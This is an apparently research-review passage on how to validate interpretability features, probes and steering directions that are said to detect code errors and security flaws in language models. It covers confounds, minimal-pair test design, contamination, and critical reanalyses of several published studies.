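Simple counts can predict which functions are labelled vulnerable about as well as trained detectors do. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 23 properties of each PrimeVul function, such as the numbers of loops and pointer operations. Its F1 was 20.3%, against 20.7% for the best of five language models they trained for the same task. The number of local variables alone was enough to reach over 90% of the classifier's score.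 Risse and colleagues got results comparable to leading detectors from word counts, which ignore the order of the code. Both studies concern older and mostly small detectors, but the shortcuts are in the data, so a feature search can find them too.

*Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) compares activations in Gemma 2 2B on 236 vulnerable and 236 other functions from PrimeVul. It reports roughly 25,000 to 220,000 active units per layer for the vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for the others. Differences in function length may explain part of this gap. The counts far exceed the 2,304 entries in the model's residual stream, so they are probably totals over all tokens, which would grow with length. The paper doesn't mention length when it describes how the functions were sampled.

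Several other confounds matter for labels like "code error" and "unsafe code":

- Names and comments: a function called `test_crash` tells the reader what to expect. Words outside the code matter as well. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, changed only the stated author, the task description or an earlier verdict, and this shifted the security judgements of all eight models they tested.
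- Risky functions: `strcpy` is more common in code with overflows, but most calls to it are harmless.
- Project style: if most faulty functions come from one project, a feature for that project's naming habits will look like a defect detector. In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026), average precision fell from about 0.64 on a random split to about 0.43 when the classifier learned from FFmpeg, a video program, and was tested on QEMU, a machine emulator. A different base rate in QEMU may account for some of this.
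- Task difficulty: a model fails more often on hard exercises, so a feature that responds to hard exercises will predict failed tests without detecting any error.
- Error messages: in a terminal session, the message that follows a faulty line can activate the feature instead of the fault.

### Changing only the defect

The main remedy for these confounds is the minimal pair, two programs that differ only in the defect and so share their project, task, style and most of their identifiers. *VISION* (2025) builds such pairs by making the smallest edit that changes a function from vulnerable to safe or back. For model-written code, a correct and an incorrect solution to the same exercise can be paired in a similar way, though they usually differ in more than the error.

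Pairs made from real repairs are less closely matched. PrimeVul has 5,480 pairs that share at least 80% of their text, and the vulnerable and repaired versions have nearly equal average lengths. But a repair usually adds a check, so the repaired version tends to be slightly longer. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) found that it was longer in 87.5% of the pairs examined. A rule that labels the shorter version vulnerable would therefore be right in 87.5% of those pairs using length alone.

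The same study trained probes on the activations of 67 models. On the 564 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 5%, the probes picked the vulnerable version with a median accuracy of 78%, so they were not relying on length alone. On the 125 pairs in which the repair had removed code, the median was 55%, close to chance. The probes had apparently learned to recognise added code, such as a new check, rather than the flaw. To detect this, a test set needs repairs that remove code as well as repairs that add it.

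Hand-made variants can separate the remaining explanations. For the `copy_string` overflow, they could look like this:

| Program | Overflow? | A wrong response suggests that the feature tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with `malloc(strlen(s))` | Yes | Something other than this flaw |
| Repaired, with `malloc(strlen(s) + 1)` | No | String copying in general |
| Original plus `if (s == NULL) return NULL;` | Yes | The absence of checks |
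| Whole body replaced by `return strdup(s);` | No | Short functions |
| Original with `s` and `d` renamed | Yes | Variable names |
| Repaired, with the comment `/* overflow! */` | No | Words about errors |
| `char d[6]; strcpy(d, "hello");` | No | `strcpy` itself |

The renamed version is an example of a meaning-preserving rewrite. *LLMxCPG* (2025) tests detectors by replacing parameter names with random tokens and deleting comments. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of such methods, also describes inserting and moving comments. In C, a researcher can check many of these rewrites exactly by compiling both versions without debugging information and comparing the machine code. It should normally be identical if the rewrite only renames local variables or deletes comments.

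The test set also needs controls that discuss bugs but contain no faulty code, such as a crash log or a security advisory about a buffer overflow. If the feature fires on both, "memory error" may still be a fair label for the topic, but not for a defect in a program.

### Scoring pairs and splitting the data

Given a faulty program and its repaired version, the feature can fire on the faulty version only, the repaired version only, both or neither. Ding and colleagues report all four outcomes for their detectors, and the first two need to be compared with each other. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 classified both versions correctly in 2.3% of 564 test pairs and both incorrectly in 1.2%. That is about 13 pairs against 7, a difference that chance could easily produce. It called both versions harmless in 88% of the pairs.

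Both functions in a pair should go either in the final test or in the data used to choose the feature, its threshold and its pooling rule. Otherwise the final test will contain near-copies of functions that influenced those choices. Ding and colleagues found that exact copies of training functions made up 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 18.9% in CVEfixes, both older datasets. They removed copies by comparing the text without spaces and line breaks, kept all functions from the same commit together, and used the most recent commits for the final test.

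Keeping each project on one side of the split is stricter and guards against the influence of project style. Random splits, like the one Melo and colleagues used for their Java data, don't keep projects together. Splitting by project name could still put the same operating system on both sides, because Zhang and Chen's release lists `linux` and `linux-2.6` as separate projects. Large projects also need a limit on how much they contribute, since Linux and Chrome supply 37% of that release.

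### Why pairs need a random sample beside them

Testing a feature on pairs of faulty functions and their repaired versions shows whether it can tell a defect from its repair, but not how often it would be right when it fires on ordinary code. Half of the functions in such a set are faulty, a far higher proportion than in any naturally occurring code. The other half are repaired versions of the faulty ones, and a feature is more likely to fire on these than on ordinary code.

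The feature in the earlier example had a recall of 60% and a false-firing rate of 2%, so its precision was 77% at a base rate of 10% and 23% at a base rate of 1%. If it also fires on 30% of repaired versions, its precision on pairs is 60/90, or 67%. The pairs understate its precision at the 10% base rate and greatly overstate it at the 1% base rate.

A random sample of functions from whole projects provides the missing figure. Functions in the sample that appear sound still need checking, because a dataset's "non-vulnerable" label usually means only that nobody has recorded a flaw. Zhang and Chen found that 10% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable in the three datasets were also labelled non-vulnerable, usually in a different dataset.

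### Flaws that the model may have read about

Language models are trained on public code and on the advisories and blog posts that explain its flaws. A feature may therefore fire on a well-known faulty function because the model has memorized that it is faulty. This contamination can make the feature's recall look better than it would be on new bugs. The PrimeVul dataset has been public since 2024, yet *Trusting the Tool* (2026) and *SBVUL* (2026) draw their test functions from it.

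The best protection is to use flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends. Many are available, since yearly submissions to the public list of vulnerabilities rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to figures from the US standards agency NIST cited by Zhang and Chen. In April 2026, NIST announced it would add details to new entries in order of risk, so a researcher may have to classify many recent flaws by hand.

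A flaw disclosed after the model's training cutoff may still be in code the model has seen, since the faulty function could have been public for ten years. Such a flaw is usually still suitable for the test set, because the model can't have learned of it from an announcement that didn't exist during training. Comparing these flaws with older ones of the same kind shows how much recall depends on familiarity. Renaming variables and functions makes recognition harder, but a model may still recognise the structure of well-known code.

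### A protocol for the label "memory error"

The label first needs a precise definition. Here, a memory error is a read or write that falls outside an allocated block or inside a freed one, and that AddressSanitizer reports when the program runs on an input it can receive. This excludes memory leaks and null pointer dereferences, which would need separate tests.

PrimeVul has fewer suitable pairs than its size suggests. *Trusting the Tool* selected functions of up to 150 lines with suitable kinds of flaws from PrimeVul's test pairs and found 187 pairs in 60 projects, including 38 from TensorFlow. With a limit of ten pairs per project, as in *SBVUL*, at most 139 would remain, and these include null pointers and infinite loops. Zhang and Chen's confirmed functions offer more choice, with 1,673 out-of-bounds writes and 1,674 out-of-bounds reads. Flaws should be chosen from the sanitizer's report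 because the official categories are unreliable. For example, the zstd overflow is officially recorded as a race condition, a fault in the timing of parallel operations.

| Part of the test set | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Development pairs, from projects used nowhere else | 100 | Nothing; they serve to choose the threshold and pooling rule |
| Recorded pairs, at most ten per project | 200 | Discrimination and recall |
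| Pairs disclosed after the model's cutoff | 100 | The effect of contamination |
| Rewrites of 100 of the recorded pairs, four per function | 800 | Dependence on names, comments and irrelevant checks |
| Safe uses of `strcpy`, `memcpy` and similar calls | 200 | Dependence on risky functions |
| Advisories, crash logs and other text about memory errors | 200 | Dependence on the topic |
| Random functions from whole projects | 5,000 | Precision at a natural base rate |

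Half of the recorded pairs should have a repair that shortens the function, so that a test using only length scores 50%. If such repairs make up one pair in eight, as in the data with the 67 models, finding 100 requires searching about 800 pairs.

The researcher runs each pair's triggering input on both versions under the sanitizer. The input must make the faulty version fail but not the repaired one. Fuzzing the repaired version for a day, or using a bounded proof where feasible, reduces the risk that it contains a second, unrecorded error. For recent flaws without a known triggering input, an agent can search for one. Zhang and Chen's audit took about 20 minutes of agent time per function and cost $60,000 in total, or less than $2 per function.

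The main score is the share of pairs in which the feature is stronger on the faulty version, with ties counting half. If that share is 60%, the 95% interval is 53% to 67% with 200 pairs, but 46% to 72% with 50, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Real effects can be this small, as in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), where probes ranked the vulnerable version higher in 61–67% of 147 pairs with unfamiliar kinds of bugs. Because there are only 100 recent pairs, a drop of less than about 12 percentage points from the older pairs to the recent ones could be chance.

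The 5,000 random functions provide enough alarms to measure precision. If 1% of them contain errors, the feature in the example would fire on about 129 functions, 30 of them correctly. Checking all 129 by hand or by execution would give a precision of 23%, with an interval of 17% to 31%. The feature would also miss about 20 errors, which would be too scattered to find, so recall has to be measured on the pairs.

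The researcher should run three baselines on the same data: function length, the number of local variables and a text search for risky calls. Before looking at any activations, they should also write down what would count as failure. A reasonable rule is to reject "memory error" as a label for the defect if the interval for the main score includes 50%, if a baseline does as well as the feature, or if the rewrites change more than a tenth of the feature's classifications.

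## How well do error features agree with test suites and bug fixes?

No published study appears to have tested a "code error" or "memory error" feature with a protocol like this one. The closest studies use test suites and bug fixes as oracles, and several report high scores. Most of those scores depend heavily on how often the model fails, how hard the problems are or how the programs look, so they are weak evidence that anything inside the model marks the errors in a particular program.

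### An "incorrect code" feature that fires almost everywhere

Tahimic and Cheng made the most direct comparison between single SAE features and a program oracle. They tested Gemma 2 2B on exercises from MBPP, a collection of about 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contained a description, the three tests that decided whether a program was correct, and the comment `# Solution:`. Using the search described earlier, they found one feature for incorrect programs and one for correct ones.

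The "incorrect" feature had an F1 of 0.821, and the "correct" feature had an F1 of 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that models represent incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but have no matching representation of correct code. They suggest using the "incorrect" feature to flag programs for developers to review.

However, the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so a rule that flags everything would be right about 70% of the time. The paper gives percentages rather than counts, but they all fit a final test set of 388 problems, of which the model solved 116 and failed 272. For example, the paper's 83.62% is 97 of 116, and its 4.04% is 11 of 272. The counts below reproduce the published precision, recall and F1 of both features to three decimals.

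| Feature | Fires on failing programs (of 272) | Fires on passing programs (of 116) | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 268 | 113 | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.04 |
| "Correct" | 169 | 96 | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.460 | 0.20 |

The "incorrect" feature fires on all but seven of the 388 problems, including 97% of those that the model solved. Flagging every program as incorrect would give a slightly higher F1. At these cut-offs, the "correct" feature is more informative, since it fires on 83% of passing programs but only 62% of failing ones. Its F1 is lower because passing programs are rarer, so the asymmetry that Tahimic and Cheng found is an effect of the base rate.

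The main conclusion doesn't depend on the reconstructed counts. If both features were scored on the same programs, their precision and recall already limit the failing share $q$. False alarms of the "incorrect" feature, as a share of all programs, come to

$$0.985\,q\left(\frac{1}{0.703} - 1\right) = 0.416\,q.$$

The passing programs that the "incorrect" feature flags can't outnumber all passing programs, so $0.416\,q \le 1 - q$, where $q$ is the share of programs that fail. That makes $q$ at most 71%. The same reasoning for the "correct" feature gives $1.459\,(1-q) \le q$, so $q$ is at least 59%. The "incorrect" feature flags a share $0.416\,q/(1-q)$ of passing programs, which is 61% when $q$ is 59% and 100% when $q$ is 71%. Readers can run this check on any paper that gives precision and recall for both classes but not the base rate.

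Both features have an AUROC of about 0.6, so their activation strength is somewhat related to the outcome. The cut-off discards most of this information for the "incorrect" feature, as a cut-off tuned for F1 would. How Tahimic and Cheng chose the features may also have contributed. Their t-statistic used only non-zero activations, so it compared how strongly a feature fires and ignored how often. They excluded features that are common in general text, but every prompt ended with the comment `# Solution:`. A feature that responds to this comment could pass that filter and still fire on almost every problem.

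The "incorrect" feature's F1 of 0.772 in the version of Gemma that Google trained to follow instructions is also weak evidence of robustness. That model failed 61.6% of the problems, so flagging every answer as incorrect would give an F1 of 0.762.

Tahimic and Cheng also found that F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986 when they raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, from 0 to 1.4. They attribute this to anomalies remaining detectable. But they read the feature before the model writes anything, so a given prompt produces the same activation at any temperature, and only whether the programs failed can have changed. Flagging every program would give an F1 of 0.986 if 97% of them failed, and a small model may well fail that often at that temperature.

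For the same reason, a correct and an incorrect program for the same problem would have exactly the same activation. The feature can only predict failure, so "incorrect code" is the wrong kind of label for it, no matter how high its precision is.

### Steering towards correct code

For steering, Tahimic and Cheng chose different features, ones that fire on a larger share of one class than of the other. The best "correct" feature's firing rate was 22 percentage points higher on solved problems than on failed ones. Adding its direction to the residual stream fixed 11 of the 272 failing programs (4.04%) and broke 17 of the 116 passing ones (14.66%), which would reduce the number of solved problems from 116 to 110.

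Some of the repairs were real. In one, a function that should count the characters in a string had returned zero for each of them, and the steered version counted them correctly. But any disturbance changes what a model writes, so some failing programs will pass by luck. When Tahimic and Cheng removed a feature unrelated to correctness as a control, 15 failing programs (5.5%) started to pass. Removal differs from steering, so the comparison is rough, but 11 repairs are not clearly more than chance would produce.

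One proposal for avoiding the damage from steering is to steer only when the "incorrect" feature predicts a failure. With the published cut-off, this would change very little, because the feature also fires on 113 of the 116 problems the model solves.

The removal experiments tested whether the model needs a feature. They changed every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along the feature's direction $d$:

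$$W \;\rightarrow\; W - W d^{\top} d.$$

Removing the "correct" steering direction broke 97 of the 116 passing programs (83.6%), while removing the control broke 22 (19.0%). The model clearly depends on this direction, but "start writing code" may describe it better than "correct code". Removing it turned working programs into comments or empty strings, and the direction mostly makes spaces, tabs and comment marks more likely. A parser could help decide between the two labels, because removing a correctness direction should leave programs that parse but give wrong answers.

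The "incorrect" steering direction did not work in either experiment. Adding it made the model repeat the digit 8, and removing it fixed only 6 failing programs, fewer than removing the control did.

### Java bugs and their repairs

Bug repairs are a different kind of oracle because they supply a faulty and a corrected version of the same function. Melo and colleagues tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small on three sets of Java repairs. For each SAE, they picked the features that changed most between the two versions and used them to train a random forest classifier to recognise the faulty ones. They report F1 scores of up to 0.89.

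| Dataset | Kind of bug | Pairs | Functions in the test set | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | Recent bugs from public projects | 90 | 36 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Defects4J | Older bugs from public projects | 488 | About 195 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| HumanEval | Bugs inserted into exercises | 162 | About 65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The test sets are a random 20% of each dataset, so the best result rests on about 36 functions. If the classifier were right about 32 of them, the 95% interval for its accuracy would be 75% to 96%. Melo and colleagues trained classifiers for many layers and numbers of features, and they describe no separate data for choosing the best classifier. Choosing it by its test score would make the result look somewhat better than it is, but a classifier that guesses at random is very unlikely to reach 0.89 on 36 functions by luck alone.

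They don't state whether the two versions of a function always stayed on the same side of the split. Separating them would probably lower the scores, because a classifier that had memorized the faulty version would tend to classify its near-identical repair as faulty too.

The order of the three scores is more informative than the highest score. The inserted bugs are the closest to true minimal pairs, and the F1 on them is no better than it would be if everything were flagged. On the real repairs, the classifiers may have recognised added code instead of the flaw, as the probes in the study of 67 models apparently did.

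The results also don't belong to any single feature. Melo and colleagues ranked each feature $j$ by its average absolute change across $N$ pairs:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\, z_j(\text{faulty}_i) - z_j(\text{repaired}_i) \,\right|.$$

Suppose one feature is 5 units higher on the faulty version in half of the pairs and 5 units lower in the other half. It scores 5, although it can't show on its own which version is faulty. A feature that is always 1 unit higher on the faulty version scores only 1, even though the label "bug" would fit it better. The ranking favours features that respond to edits, and the forest then has to identify the faulty version from a combination of them.

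Two of the published examples show where individual features fire. The first is a GPT-2 Small feature that is active where a function joins the parts of a web address. The faulty function adds a slash even when no database name follows, and the repaired one adds it only when there is a name. Both versions join strings, so activity there doesn't show whether the feature detects the bug or ordinary string handling. The second feature comes from the earliest layer of Gemma, where activations still mostly reflect the token itself rather than its context. A feature that early is more likely to recognise a symbol than a mistake in how several lines fit together.

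Melo and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones, including classifiers that used only word frequencies, weighted so that rare words count for more, and three language models that they trained for the task. The Gemma-based classifiers scored higher on all three datasets, so vocabulary alone probably doesn't account for the results, but the comparison doesn't rule out other superficial cues. The researchers warn that the features may reflect token statistics, because other work has found that SAEs trained on randomly initialised models also produce features that look interpretable.

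### Correct programs or familiar style?

Other researchers fit a single direction to the difference between correct and incorrect programs. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, did this for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then gave each model four solutions to a problem and picked the one furthest along the direction. This method picked the correct solution in 50–56% of cases on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks that call software libraries, and in 41–61% on the simpler exercises of HumanEval. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Asking the models how confident they were did worse than the direction on both benchmarks.

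However, the correct solution was always the benchmark's own reference solution, and the three incorrect ones were attempts by language models. A direction for "written by a language model" would do well on such a test even if it didn't track errors. The programs do differ in more than correctness. When Ribeiro and Devanbu picked the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability, they got the reference solution in only about 5–6% of the BigCodeBench tasks. That is far below the 25% expected by chance, so the reference solutions must be unusual by these models' standards.

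Style can't fully explain the results, because the direction also helped when all the candidates were the model's own attempts. On BigCodeBench, the best version of the method solved 51.1% more problems than the model's single direct answer. Picking an attempt at random solved 32.5% more than the direct answer, so picking with the direction solved roughly 14% more problems than picking at random.

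In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tried 576 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt, token position, fitting method and fitting data. The mean-difference method generally beat the alternative, but almost no other result held on both benchmarks. With one type of prompt, averaging activations over the program gave 71–77% on BigCodeBench, against 48–54% for the last token. On HumanEval the last token was better, with 65–75% against 50–64%.

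The data used to fit the directions mattered even more. On BigCodeBench, average accuracy was 52% for directions fitted on other BigCodeBench tasks, 35% for those fitted on beginners' exercises and 22%, no better than guessing, for those fitted on problems a language model had invented.

Ribeiro and colleagues also built minimal pairs by making small edits to reference solutions, such as changing `+` to `-`, and keeping only the edited versions that failed the tests. A direction fitted on such pairs from BigCodeBench identified the correct version in 83.3% of new pairs, where guessing gives 50%. But it identified the correct solution among the four candidates in only 19.6% of cases, compared with 56.7% for directions fitted on the original, uncontrolled pairs. Choosing a better layer raised the 19.6% only to 32.9%. On HumanEval, switching from the original pairs to minimal pairs lowered accuracy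 much less, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

They conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging whether an independent attempt is correct. A direction fitted on edited copies may, for instance, react to a line that doesn't fit the surrounding code. A model's own mistake usually does fit, because the model wrote the whole program around the same misunderstanding.

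The loss of the style cue is another possible explanation, since both members of a minimal pair come from the reference solution. But accuracy stayed at 19.0% when a language model rewrote the edited copies, which should have restored some of the cue. This result counts against the explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because a rewritten reference solution may still resemble the original more than an independent attempt does.

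The result means that minimal pairs are necessary but not sufficient for testing feature labels. A feature could pass the pair test for "code error" and still be useless for detecting the errors that models or programmers actually make. The test set also needs several independent solutions to each problem, some correct and some incorrect.

### Recognising hard problems

Problem difficulty, one of the confounds listed earlier, may account for much of probes' success. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, using 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Its AUROC on new problems was 0.881.

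Prompt length alone predicted the model's failures with an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore subtracted the part of each activation that was linearly predictable from prompt length. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.842, so it was using more than length.

It may have been using the difficulty of the problems, which came in easy, medium and hard tiers. Suppose each tier made up a third of the problems, and the model solved 80%, 30% and 5% of them. The overall pass rate would be 38%, close to the 40% that Di Cicco observed, and a rule based only on the tier would have an AUROC of 0.85. With one attempt per problem, the data can't show whether the signal came from the problem or from the particular attempt.

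Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether a predictor detects failures in individual attempts or only the task's difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two repair tasks from Django, a library for building websites. An AI agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but exactly 0.50, which is chance level, among the attempts at either task.

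The same happens on a large scale. In one of their datasets, a predictor based only on each task's difficulty had an AUROC of 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks. Over 99.9% of the comparisons behind the overall figure were between different combinations of task and model. Real monitors that used an agent's early steps reached only 0.50–0.55 within tasks. The researchers estimate that using a monitor to stop runs early would be worthwhile only if its AUROC were at least about 0.84–0.93.

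In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied this distinction to probes for program correctness. They had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs for each problem and ran the tests on all of them. The correct and incorrect programs come from the same model, so this also removes the difference in authorship. Pooled AUROC compares correct and incorrect programs across all problems, while within-problem AUROC compares them only within the same problem.

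| Where the probe reads the activation | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problem | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| End of the finished program | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| After a question about whether the program is correct | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did about as well as one given the finished program when results were pooled across problems. Within a single problem, the prompt-only probe is at chance because all ten programs share one prompt, and the probe given the program reaches only 0.620. The pooled AUROC of nearly 0.9 therefore mostly measures how well the probe identifies hard problems.

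The gpt-oss result is the best evidence in these studies that activations carry information about the particular program. But the within-problem AUROC of 0.781 applies only when the probe is tested on the programming language it was trained on. Training it on one of Python, C++ and Java and testing it on another lowered the AUROC to 0.623. A general feature for "incorrect program" should transfer between languages better than that, as Claude's "code error" feature did for one typo in Python, C and Scheme.

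After a change of language, the methods that Campos and colleagues tested had within-problem AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.64 and pooled AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81. These methods included Ribeiro and Devanbu's direction-fitting procedure, so its success with four candidates doesn't carry over to comparing one model's attempts in a new language.

The pooled figures also fell when the test data changed. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.844 on new problems from that benchmark and 0.656 on BigCodeBench. Most of that drop came from the harder test, since a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reached only 0.688 there. The BigCodeBench probe scored 0.697 on LiveCodeBench. Asking the model whether each program was correct, and using the probability it gave to "Yes", scored 0.815 on the same LiveCodeBench programs.

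Such probes are still useful for deciding which problems need careful testing, but they don't support the label "code error", which describes a program. A researcher testing an error feature should collect several programs per problem and report the within-problem score next to the pooled one. The within-problem AUROC of Tahimic and Cheng's "incorrect" feature must be 0.5, because the feature has only one value per prompt.

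Campos and colleagues also found that a signal can control a model's answer about an error without tracking the error itself. In certain layers of gpt-oss, they identified six activation dimensions that determine whether the model answers "Yes" or "No" when asked if a program is correct. Copying the values of these dimensions from one program's run into another's produced the intended answer more than 90% of the time. But when a probe on the same dimensions was used to predict whether the model's answer was right, its AUROC in a new programming language was 0.52–0.58, no better than with six random dimensions. Steering an "error" feature could likewise change what a model reports about a program, as when Claude invented an error message, but this wouldn't show that the feature is accurate.

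Conversely, a probe can find information that the model can't use yet. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran short Python programs to get their exact output, then looked for that output in a model's activations. In their main model, a probe could read the output on average 10.7 layers before the model's own remaining layers could.

### Type errors and run-time errors

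Type errors and crashes would allow a stricter test of error features than failed exercises do. A type checker applies fixed rules, and an interpreter stops at a particular line and reports the kind of error, so neither result depends on how thorough a test suite is.

Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, come close to such a test. They took Python and TypeScript programs that had passed a type checker, hid one type, and had StarCoderBase, a family of code models, fill it in. When the model was right, they renamed variables and types or deleted other type annotations until it made a mistake. The edits did not change what the program did. They used the average difference between the model's activations before and after the edits as a steering direction.

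Adding this direction to the smaller model's activations often restored the right answer. Where the edits had renamed types, it corrected 90% of the mistakes in Python programs and 75% in TypeScript, all in files not used to build the direction. Directions built from one language also worked in the other, a stronger transfer than any of the correctness probes achieved. Lucchetti and Guha interpret the direction as helping the model to recognise that its task is to predict a type. It doesn't stand for "type error", because both versions of each program were sound and only the model's guess differed.

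To test a "type error" feature, a researcher would instead need programs that a type checker accepts and rejects, ideally in pairs that differ by one edit. The single-edit method of Ribeiro and colleagues could produce these pairs if it used only the edits they deliberately blocked, which would cause a simple type error, such as subtracting one string from another.

Error features can be tested on crashes using the existing dataset from *Static Prediction of Runtime Errors by Learning to Execute Programs* (2022), which groups Python programs by the error they raise. The training set has about 1.88 million programs that ran without an error, 21,540 that raised a `NameError`, 21,414 that raised a `TypeError` and 7,505 that raised an `IndexError`. Some errors, such as memory errors (eight programs) and runaway recursion (two), are too rare to test.

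The misspelt `rihgt` that first drew attention to Claude's "code error" feature raises a `NameError` in Python. A researcher with access to a comparable feature could check whether it fires on the other programs with that error, and whether it fires at the line where Python stopped. Testing it on the `TypeError` and `IndexError` programs would then show whether "code error" or "undefined name" is the more accurate label. Because these programs are ordinary program files, they would also help distinguish "code error" from "an error message comes next".

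## How well do security features agree with static analyzers, and do they drive the code a model writes?

Researchers have tested security signals against static analyzers more directly than they have tested error signals, but both kinds are mostly probes and fitted directions rather than single SAE features. The security probes agree with their oracles in about 70% to 87% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Several groups have also steered models with such directions and run CodeQL on the generated code. For some weaknesses, CodeQL then flags far fewer programs. Showing that the code is safer is harder, because steering can reduce an analyzer's warnings without fixing anything.

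### Probes against CodeQL and known repairs

Yan and Yao made the largest comparison between model activations and CodeQL's results. Their dataset, CodeSec-Pairs, covers five weaknesses in Python, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote all the programs. For each task, they sampled ten answers to an ordinary prompt and ten to a prompt that asked for a vulnerability, then used CodeQL to sort the answers into safe and vulnerable. They trained their probes only on the 4,260 pairs, out of 9,342, that combine a safe and a vulnerable answer to the same ordinary prompt.

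Pairing safe and vulnerable answers to the same prompt prevents a probe from scoring well just by recognising the task, which is the main problem with many probes for correct code. Each task contributes equal numbers of safe and vulnerable programs, so a probe that recognised only the task would be right half the time. The probes on whole layers agreed with CodeQL on 71% to 87% of the validation programs, depending on the security weakness.

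These figures may still overstate the probes' performance somewhat. Yan and Yao kept the version of each probe that did best on the validation programs. They also split the data by pair, so programs for the same task could end up on both sides of the split. Few of the pairs are minimal, too. GPT-4.1 compared the two programs in each pair and found a single focused change in only 6% to 9% of pairs and a substantial rewrite in 22% to 50%.

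Yan and Yao report no comparison between the probe and a text search, which would have been a useful baseline. In 71% of the pairs for unsafe deserialization, where a program turns untrusted data back into objects, the safe program replaces a dangerous function with a safer one. Searching for names such as `pickle.loads` might therefore match CodeQL's results at least as well as the probe does.

Yu and colleagues used repairs instead of an analyzer as the oracle for their probes. Their data came from SVEN, which pairs vulnerable functions with repaired versions and covers nine CWEs. Probes on Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters were right 69%, 79% and 82% of the time, while the same models were right 51%, 49% and 40% of the time when asked directly. The activations clearly contain information that the answers do not, but Yu and colleagues' word "precise" is too strong.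 If 1% of functions were vulnerable and the best probe were equally accurate on vulnerable and safe code, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. Each input also included worked examples of vulnerable and safe code, and without them the probes' accuracy was 66% to 75%.

The most closely matched pairs of programs concern cryptography. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) built 48,000 such pairs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. The two programs in a pair differ in one decision, such as whether to hash with SHA-256 or the broken SHA-1, or whether to use a random or a fixed key. A written policy for each of ten kinds of misuse determines which version is secure, and a program checks that the code follows the policy.

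Lu and colleagues left one kind of misuse or one language out of the probes' training data, then tested the probes on it. The AUROC at the best layer, averaged over both tests, ranged from 0.78 to 0.82 across the five models. Recognising a familiar misuse in a new language is probably easier than recognising an unfamiliar kind of misuse, so the score for unfamiliar kinds is probably below the average.

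The models' activations also suggest that "insecure code" is too broad a label. For each pair of programs, subtracting the insecure program's activations from the secure one's gives a vector that represents the repair. Repairs of the same misuse in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. For repairs of different misuses in the same language, the average was only 0.10 to 0.13. Inside these models, replacing a weak hash function in Java resembles doing so in Python much more than it resembles lengthening a key in Java.

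### Do the best detectors drive the output?

A probe can read a signal that the model never uses. To test for this, Yan and Yao trained a probe on the output of each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads, the components of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They separately measured how much each head affects the choice between safe and vulnerable code.

The second measurement is a knockout. The researchers feed the model a fixed safe answer and a fixed vulnerable answer to the same prompt $p$, and record how probable the model makes each. They repeat this with the output of one head set to zero. With $\mathcal{L}(r \mid p)$ as the average log-probability per token of answer $r$, the model's margin in favour of the safe answer is

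$$\delta = \mathcal{L}(r_{\text{safe}} \mid p) - \mathcal{L}(r_{\text{vuln}} \mid p),$$

and the head's causal effect is the average change in that margin over many pairs:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\delta_{\text{head removed}} - \delta_{\text{head intact}}\right).$$

Suppose the safe answer scores −0.50 and the vulnerable one −0.45, so the margin is −0.05. Without the head, the scores are −0.58 and −0.47, and the margin is −0.11. The effect is −0.06, which means that removing the head made the safe answer relatively less likely, so the head normally promotes safe code. A positive effect would mean that it promotes vulnerable code.

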